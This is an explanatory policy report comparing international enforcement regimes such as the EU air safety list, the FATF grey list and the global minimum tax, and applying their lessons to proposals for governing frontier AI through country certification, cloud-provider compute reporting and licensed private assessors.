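The EU's list of banned airlines goes a little further. Delpero (2026), in *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*, explains that a listed airline may not even fly over the EU, and that the Commission can list airlines that do not fly to Europe in order to warn travellers. The list began in 2006, after an Egyptian charter jet crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh in 2004 and killed 148 people, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the passengers had no easy way to know. The list had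 154 airlines in June 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considered inadequate, 22 came from Russia, and the other six were listed for their own failings.

Passengers add to the pressure. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would keep a booking on a listed airline. However, half had never heard of the list, and people do not always do what they tell pollsters they would.

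The sanction pushed Kyrgyzstan's regulator to act against some of its own airlines, but only after 20 years. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines when it created the list and removed them only in June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the country's authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban.

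The Russian case is less encouraging. Many aircraft in Russian fleets belonged to foreign leasing companies and were registered in Bermuda. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and sanctions followed, Bermuda suspended the aircraft's safety certificates. Russia put the aircraft on its own register without Bermuda's consent and kept flying them. The EU added the airlines to its air safety list, but sanctions had already closed European airspace to them, so the listing had almost no effect on them.

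It is much harder to show that downgrades and bans prevent accidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 200,000 flights a year and one fatal accident per million flights, and a downgrade leads it to halve that rate. It would then expect one accident every ten years instead of one every five. The chance of five years without an accident would rise only from 37 to 61 per cent, so an accident-free five years would be weak evidence that the downgrade had worked. Researchers can pool data from many countries, but the downgraded ones differ from the rest in income, terrain and the age of their aircraft. There is good evidence that governments change their laws and hire inspectors to regain a rating, but little direct evidence that these changes save lives, though it is plausible that they do.

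### Money laundering and the grey list

Someone hiding criminal money needs only one country where banks ask no questions. Once the money is in an account there, other banks may treat it as ordinary foreign funds. The G7 group of large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them.

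Officials from other countries review each country's compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force. They read its laws, visit its regulators, police and banks, and grade how well the laws match the recommendations and how effective they are in practice. A country with poor grades gets time to improve. If it does not improve enough, the task force places it under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and agrees on a plan with deadlines. Reviewers visit again before the country can leave the list. A separate black list covers the worst cases, and Iran and North Korea have been on it for years.

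Banks often check a grey-listed country's payments more closely or stop handling them, although the list doesn't require anyone to stop doing business with the country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, attributes this to banks' fear of trouble with their own regulators and of the country ending up on the black list. Smaller countries depend on large foreign banks to process payments in dollars and euros, a service known as correspondent banking, and have no good substitute if those banks withdraw.

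*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, used machine learning to predict what a listed country's capital inflows would have been without the listing, and found that listing reduced them by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The Inter-American study looked for a sudden break at the date of listing and found a much smaller drop, of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable. Banks and investors often expect a listing and pull back during the review, which a test of the listing date would miss. Countries also tend to get into trouble with the task force when they have other problems, and the model may not remove all of those effects from the larger estimate. Listing clearly reduces capital inflows, but the size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of several.

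The Inter-American study also found that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after leaving the list. It attributes this partly to banking relationships that do not resume. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to reform before they are listed than afterwards.

Critics say that countries can satisfy the reviewers by passing laws that change little. Partly in response to such criticism, the task force has graded effectiveness as well as law since 2013. Ronald Pol, a researcher from New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy deprives criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their money, while compliance costs banks and businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The percentage is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but it would have to be far too low for the system to look effective.

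Poor countries bear much of the burden. They have fewer officials to write the laws and supervise the banks, and foreign banks that earn little there may find it cheaper to leave than to check each customer. Families then pay more to receive money from relatives abroad. In October 2024 the task force changed its criteria so that the least developed countries ordinarily do not enter the process that leads to listing unless they pose a significant risk.

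Rich countries have faced less pressure. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to record who really owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company. In a 2014 book they reported that firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. This is evidence against the claim that havens comply only on paper, and it suggests that pressure worked on the countries it targeted.

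### The global minimum tax

A multinational company can reduce its tax by recording profits in a low-tax country. For example, a subsidiary there can own the group's patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. Staff and factories stay where they are, so R is small, and governments that want the profits compete by cutting their tax rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The rules began to apply in 2024.

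Suppose a German group has a subsidiary in a low-tax country that earns $100 million and pays 5 per cent, or $5 million, in tax. The minimum is 15 per cent, so the group owes another $10 million, whichever country collects it. (The rules exempt a small share of profit based on payroll and physical assets, but a company that only holds patents has little of either.) The low-tax country has the first claim if it has passed a domestic top-up tax. If it has not, Germany collects the $10 million from the parent company. If the parent were instead in a country that did not apply the rules, the other countries where the group operates could collect the money from its companies there.

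The design makes the low tax rate pointless for the country that offers it. If the country keeps its rate at 5 per cent, the company saves nothing and a foreign government gets the $10 million. Bermuda, which had never taxed company profits in this way, introduced a 15 per cent tax on large groups in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates brought in a top-up tax the same year, though no treaty required either of them to. This is good evidence that the mechanism changes laws. It will take longer to learn whether profits have moved, because the first returns, for 2024, were not due until mid-2026.

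A group whose home country taxes profits at 25 per cent still saves 10 percentage points by shifting them to a country that charges 15. Countries can also compete through tax breaks tied to real activity. Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* describes a new exemption for such incentives, with an optional cap of 1 per cent of the value of a group's eligible physical assets in the country. Under that cap, a data centre with $10 billion of buildings and equipment could earn its owner up to $100 million a year in tax breaks without any top-up tax, though the cap would shrink as the equipment lost value.

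The United States never adopted the rules. It has its own minimum tax on foreign profits and argued that this was enough. In 2025 Congress considered section 899, known as the "revenge tax", which would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the provision. The wider group of governments behind the agreement adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026 (Debevoise, *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals*, 2026).

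Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the exemption frees groups with an American parent from both cross-border top-up taxes, the one collected by the parent's country and the one collected by other countries. Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified at the start, according to the accounting network RSM. Grant Thornton notes that domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, and Danes's *Pillar Two* (2026) describes these taxes as the main protection for each country's tax base. The governments will review the arrangement by 2029.

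The American tax differs from the global one mainly because it lets a group average the tax on its foreign profits across countries. For example, an American group that earns $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in one that charges 28 per cent has an average foreign tax rate of 14 per cent.

| Step in the American calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foreign profit | $200m |
| Taxable part, 60 per cent | $120m |
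| American tax at 21 per cent | $25.2m |
| Credit for 90 per cent of the $28m paid abroad | $25.2m |
| American tax due | $0 |

The global rules apply country by country and would impose $15 million in tax on the untaxed profit. The American group now owes that tax only if the no-tax country collects it through its own top-up tax.

The exemption for American groups weakens a low-tax country's reason to have a top-up tax. Before 2026, a country that abolished its top-up tax handed the revenue to other governments. A country that mainly hosts American groups could now abolish the tax and become attractive to them again. None is known to have done so, and a country with many European companies has less to gain. The exemption also makes the parent company's location matter more. A group could in principle escape the cross-border taxes by putting an American parent at the top, but it would then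 come under American taxes, which many groups would find no lighter.

Other countries granted the exemption in response to a threat from the United States. Their investors cannot easily do without the US market, and the United States used that dependence to get its companies out of an agreement that relied on the same kind of pressure.

### What the agreements have in common

| Agreement | Who is judged | Sanction | How others see a breach | Market behind the sanction |
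|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Country | Members stop trading with it in the chemicals and in products that contain them | Air samples, plus countries' own reports | Two-thirds of world consumption at the start, every country now |
| US aviation rating | Country's aviation authority | No new routes to the United States, no shared ticketing with American airlines | FAA visits and ICAO audits | American air travel |
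| EU air safety list | Airline, usually through its country | Ban from EU airspace | ICAO audits and inspections at European airports | Air travel in 27 countries |
| Financial Action Task Force | Country | Public listing, after which banks become wary | Visits by foreign officials | Banks that handle dollars and euros |
| Global minimum tax | Company group, country by country | Another government collects the missing tax | Tax returns that governments share | Countries that apply the rules, including the EU's members and Japan |

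In all of these cases, a country or company that stays outside loses something it wants. Port state control works the same way, but countries could ignore the 1986 convention on ship registration without losing anything. The size of the market behind the sanction seems to matter more than the number of countries taking part, since the United States could run an effective aviation rating alone.

The sanctions also rest on a standard that many governments wrote together. A Mexican minister could dispute the FAA's findings but could not easily call ICAO's rules an American invention, because Mexico had accepted them. Company tax is the exception, and there the agreement has split, with the United States following its own rules. In the EU's centralised approval of medicines, countries share the decision as well as the standard, but these countries already have common courts and laws.

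Agreements differ greatly in how easily others can detect a breach, and this largely explains how confident anyone can be that they work. Scientists measured the ozone treaty's results in the air without needing any government's permission. The Financial Action Task Force depends on visits that a country can prepare for, and its effect on crime is the most doubtful. Tax authorities rely on returns that companies fill in, backed by audits and fines.

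Countries also have to be able to afford to comply. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for new equipment, and the FAA offered Mexico's aviation authority expert help. The Financial Action Task Force is quicker to set deadlines for poor countries than to give them money, and of the three arrangements, it is the one they complain about most.

These cases are not a fair sample, because they are well known for having achieved something. Many treaties that set a common standard without sanctions or inspectors have failed with little notice. Even in these cases, the powerful countries mostly judged others. The United States supported the ozone treaty, having already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and it runs its own aviation rating. When the task force found fault with US company law, it did not list the United States, and when the minimum tax threatened US companies, the United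 States obtained an exemption. Bermuda and Kyrgyzstan changed their rules because they needed access to larger markets. An agreement on frontier models would have to bind the United States and China, and none of these agreements has made a country of that size accept a rule it strongly opposed.

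## Designs proposed for AI

The ozone treaty and the American aviation rating gave countries a reason to adopt a common standard, and researchers have tried to design something similar for AI. One proposal would certify countries and restrict trade with those that aren't certified. Others would assign much of the checking to cloud companies or private assessors. Some American states have begun to adopt the idea of private assessors, but no group of governments has adopted any of these designs.

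### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would assess countries, as the aviation and money-laundering reviews do, and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The organization would write minimum standards with those regulators, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence use, because arms control usually takes much longer to negotiate.

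The standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. It would have to describe the training data, method and hardware to its regulator in advance. The company itself would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying the rules. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

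These are all origin rules, so on their own they would encourage developers to leave. Trager and colleagues add trade measures to prevent that. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs. In the formula for when moving pays, the import ban pushes p, the chance of losing the old market, towards 1, and the export restrictions raise R, the cost of moving.

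Sanctions usually cost the country that imposes them, so each government waits for the others to act. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so countries would enforce the rules by default and have to organise to stop.

They think international trade law allows this because the main treaties have exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. Those exceptions clearly cover dangerous products, but it is only arguable that they cover harmless products made in a forbidden way, such as a toaster designed with unlicensed AI.

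As evidence that the model works, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of the decline.

### Three hard cases for certification

If the United States declined to join, members would have to ban American AI and everything made with it, including much of the world's software. The ban would hurt members as well as the United States.

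Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries have joined and that each loses $10 billion a year by giving up the outsider's AI. Each also earns $1.5 billion a year from AI trade with every other member, which it would lose by leaving. With nine partners, a member earns $13.5 billion, so it stays. If two countries leave, the other eight each have seven partners and earn $10.5 billion, which is still enough. If a third leaves, the remaining seven each earn $9 billion, so all of them have a reason to leave.

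Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key country could set off a cascade like this. The agreement might then survive only in a weaker form, with each government deciding for itself whether to ban anything. They also accept that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear weapons or aviation. To keep the leading countries in, they suggest reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Board seats might make membership more attractive to the United States and China, but would probably not be enough on their own.

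A separate problem is AI that is used to design a product but is not part of it. A car maker might design a brake with a model from an uncertified country, and a customs officer could not tell this from the finished brake. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning products made with, but not containing, CFCs for much the same reason.

Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody auditing, in which inspectors follow a product through every firm that handles it. The Forest Stewardship Council uses it for timber because certified and uncertified planks look alike. They add that developers can mark digital files to show their origin. But an engineer can ask a chatbot a question and keep only the answer, whereas timber has to pass physically between firms.

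A narrower ban, covering AI services and products that run a model, would be much easier to enforce. It would not cover products that don't run a model, such as the brake, but it would still take customers away from the companies that sell AI, which are the ones deciding where to locate.

Open-weight models weaken even the narrower ban. A developer in an uncertified country can publish a model, and people in member countries can download it without buying anything. A developer that gives its model away also has less to lose from an import ban. Once the weights are published, member countries could act only against the people who host or use the model.

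The chip ban works better against open-weight developers, because they need chips to train a model before they can publish it, though they could keep using chips they already own. Trager and colleagues also propose that regulators control the copying and export of weights. If regulators used that power to stop developers from publishing their strongest models, open-weight developers inside the group would have a new reason to leave it.

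### Whether the conditions for certification hold

The design assumes that the leading AI countries already regulate at home, because the international body would certify their regulators. Trager and colleagues expected licensing, or something close to it, to emerge in the following years. By December 2026, only China required developers to get approval before launch, and its tests mostly concerned what chatbots say to the public. The scheme also needs an agreed safety standard for frontier models, which does not exist, and participating countries with a large enough market for the trade bans to work. The EU might provide the start of that market. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme, and that their trade policies would draw in the rest.

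Verification is weaker than in the ozone treaty. National regulators would inspect their own companies, partly so that international staff could not leak the companies' technical secrets. The body would therefore judge each country largely on evidence the country had collected about itself. Trager and colleagues suggest it could also track who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would give it some independent evidence.

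Poorer countries could object that rich ones would write the standards and then deny chips to anyone who failed to meet them. Trager and colleagues reply that the organisation would inspect companies for any government that asked, saving that government the cost of building its own regulator. Countries without frontier developers would also have seats on the board, and the organisation or a sister body would help spread the benefits of AI.

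That reply addresses the cost of joining better than the imbalance of power. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the design, has been harder on poor countries than on the United States.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

Certifying a country does not reveal who is training a model there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting that information from computing providers. Many developers rent computing from a few very large cloud companies, which already know who is paying and how much computing they use. Governments already rely on other private companies for similar help, for example by requiring banks to check their customers' identities and airlines to refuse some passengers.

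Under the scheme, a computing provider would check the identity of each large customer, so that a banned company could not rent chips through a shell company. It would record how much computing the customer used and work out whether the customer was training a model or running one. It would tell the government about training runs above a threshold, and refuse service to a developer that lacked a required licence.

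A cloud provider could estimate the size of a training run from billing records alone, without looking at the customer's code. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10^25, three times the European threshold. Training across several companies' data centres is slow and awkward, but if the customer could split the run evenly among four providers, each would see less than 10^25. A government would therefore need to combine the providers' records.

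Cloud providers cannot yet tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless they can see its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Google's cloud business would then keep records on Google's own AI researchers, and someone outside the company would have to check those records.

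Heim and colleagues write that the scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. A government can prevent some of this by regulating its own cloud companies' data centres abroad. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI computing, so their two governments could together regulate most of it. But foreign customers, especially governments, may not want an American company reporting on them to the US government. Some would switch to a local provider, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think other governments' concerns must shape the rules.

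As of December 2026, the market is still concentrated enough for the scheme to work, but no legal duty is in place. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, directed officials to require American providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs.

The scheme might also strengthen the largest cloud companies. They can afford compliance staff more easily than small rivals, and several have invested in AI developers while also renting computing power to those developers' competitors. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small, because the duties would fall only on providers able to support very large workloads, and only for customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. These limits adequately protect small providers but do less for a developer that must give detailed information about its training runs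 to a company backing its rival.

### When capability comes from running a model

Provider checks work best for large training runs, but some of a model's ability comes from the computing it uses to answer, as OpenAI's o1 showed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the model reasoned for longer or attempted each problem many times. The smaller training run would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

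This also makes arbitrage easier, because running a model takes far less computing than creating it, and copying the weights to another country is much simpler than moving a training cluster. A developer could train a model at home below the threshold, then run it intensively in a country where providers keep no records. A destination rule would still apply if the developer sold the service at home, but not if it used the model only for its own research.

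Customer checks are harder when people use finished models than when companies train them. A company training a frontier model is a large customer that stays for months. Users of finished models are far more numerous, and their software may send a stream of small requests. A provider that monitored each request would also learn a great deal about private individuals.

Ansari rated 20 tools for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically advanced government trying to deceive inspectors. Further training can remove safeguards built into a model. One person assigned the ratings, and a second checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five, so the count of 15 is only a rough guide.

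Provider checks would also miss people who run smaller models on their own computers. The checks would still help with the largest services, because serving millions of customers takes many chips.

### Assessors that developers choose

Governments are short of people who can examine advanced models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that they license private companies to do it. A government would set a required outcome and license any assessor that could show its methods achieved it. Developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, but could choose which one and switch later, so assessors would compete on price and convenience. Hadfield and Clark think this would attract investors and engineers to testing technology, which they doubt public agencies can invent. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the assessors' customers.

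One proposal uses biological weapons as its example. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group decides which companies can give high confidence that a model will not help amateurs make a dangerous toxin. The group then keeps testing the companies' work and makes the requirement more precise as it learns.

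An assessor could hold licences in several countries. In another example, seven companies, numbered 1 to 7, assess facial recognition systems. Canada accepts all seven, Japan accepts companies 1 to 6, and the United Arab Emirates accepts companies 4 to 7. A developer that hires company 4 can sell in all three countries after dealing with one assessor, although each country keeps its own targets. This design requires the least diplomacy because the United States and China would not have to agree on a technical standard.

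Because each country controls who may sell there, a developer would gain little by relocating. It could still look for the most lenient assessor, as medical device makers did with Europe's notified bodies.

Hadfield and Clark discuss that risk. They cite the credit rating agencies, which rated securities before the 2008 financial crisis without formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes, and Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the American aviation regulator had relied too heavily on the company's own checks. They recommend that governments measure each assessor's results, revoke licences when necessary and perhaps limit market shares. Officials would need the expertise whose shortage led to the proposal, and Hadfield and Clark accept that their design would ease this problem without removing it.

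Frontier AI is also a poor market for competing assessors because it has few potential clients, and an assessor with only two could hardly risk losing one. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support enough assessors, and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

### Safeguards against lenient assessors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that passed a private assessor's yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such laws.

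Ball's main safeguard is that if an assessor lost its licence for negligence, all its clients would lose their legal protection. A careful developer would then avoid an assessor whose other clients looked dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax assessor would save a developer $20 million a year and that the legal protection is worth $1 billion to the developer. Suppose also that each of the assessor's other clients has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that makes the assessor lose its licence. The developer's expected loss is about $49 million a year if the assessor has five other clients, so it should go elsewhere, but only $10 million if there is one other client, so it gains by signing up.

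The threat is therefore weakest where there are few developers, such as at the frontier. Officials might also hesitate to punish an assessor that half the industry relied on.

Ball suggests keeping assessors independent by making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from their boards and limiting how many staff come from the industry. Another useful rule, from European device law, requires manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals. A government could go further and assign the assessor itself, as the European Medicines Agency does for new drugs. Neither Ball nor Hadfield and Clark propose this, because they want assessors to compete for clients.

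California has tried the idea in two forms. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. According to a California Senate analysis, Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an assessor. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill, which failed that year.

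A revised version became law in September 2026 together with Assembly Bill 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Senate bill sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The Assembly bill requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits the bill covers. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier 2026 draft described the verification organisations as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum.

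Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, and Virginia ordered a study. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verification organisations.

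The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because it feared a separate auditing regime in each state. OpenAI supported them. A large developer can spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in sales, so compulsory audits could protect it from smaller rivals. Requiring audits only of the largest developers, as Illinois does, mostly addresses this concern. Ball also expects some assessors to specialise in start-ups or open models, but this will happen only if small clients can pay enough.

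### How far governments had gone by December 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this point.

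On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

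In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei followed with a legislative plan in November.

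| Initiative | Connecting factor | Sanction | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Statements after the Shenzhen meeting | None | None | None |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | None announced | Independent checks, in principle |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | None | Asks for tools that might provide it |
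| Amodei's plan for American law | Being a frontier developer under American law | The government could block risky training | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies |

Only Amodei's plan has all three elements, and it is national. Its power to block training would be an origin rule, so it would also have to cover American companies' foreign operations.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is plausible for compulsory testing, which costs small developers relatively more. It is less convincing for the proposed wait before developers may use a much stronger model to help build its successor, because the wait would give the leader's rivals time to catch up.

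An agreed slowdown between the United States and China would need much better verification than any of these initiatives offers, because each government would have to know what the other's data centres were doing. Cloud companies' records could show this in principle, but either government could order its companies to falsify them, and Ansari found no adequate tool for that situation. An agreement would probably need on-site inspectors or monitoring equipment that the host country could not tamper with.

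The order in which countries adopt domestic and international rules may also matter. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues expected international standards to grow out of domestic regulation. In 2025, Ball saw no path to global governance, but he argued that a country with working rules of its own would be best placed to act if one appeared.
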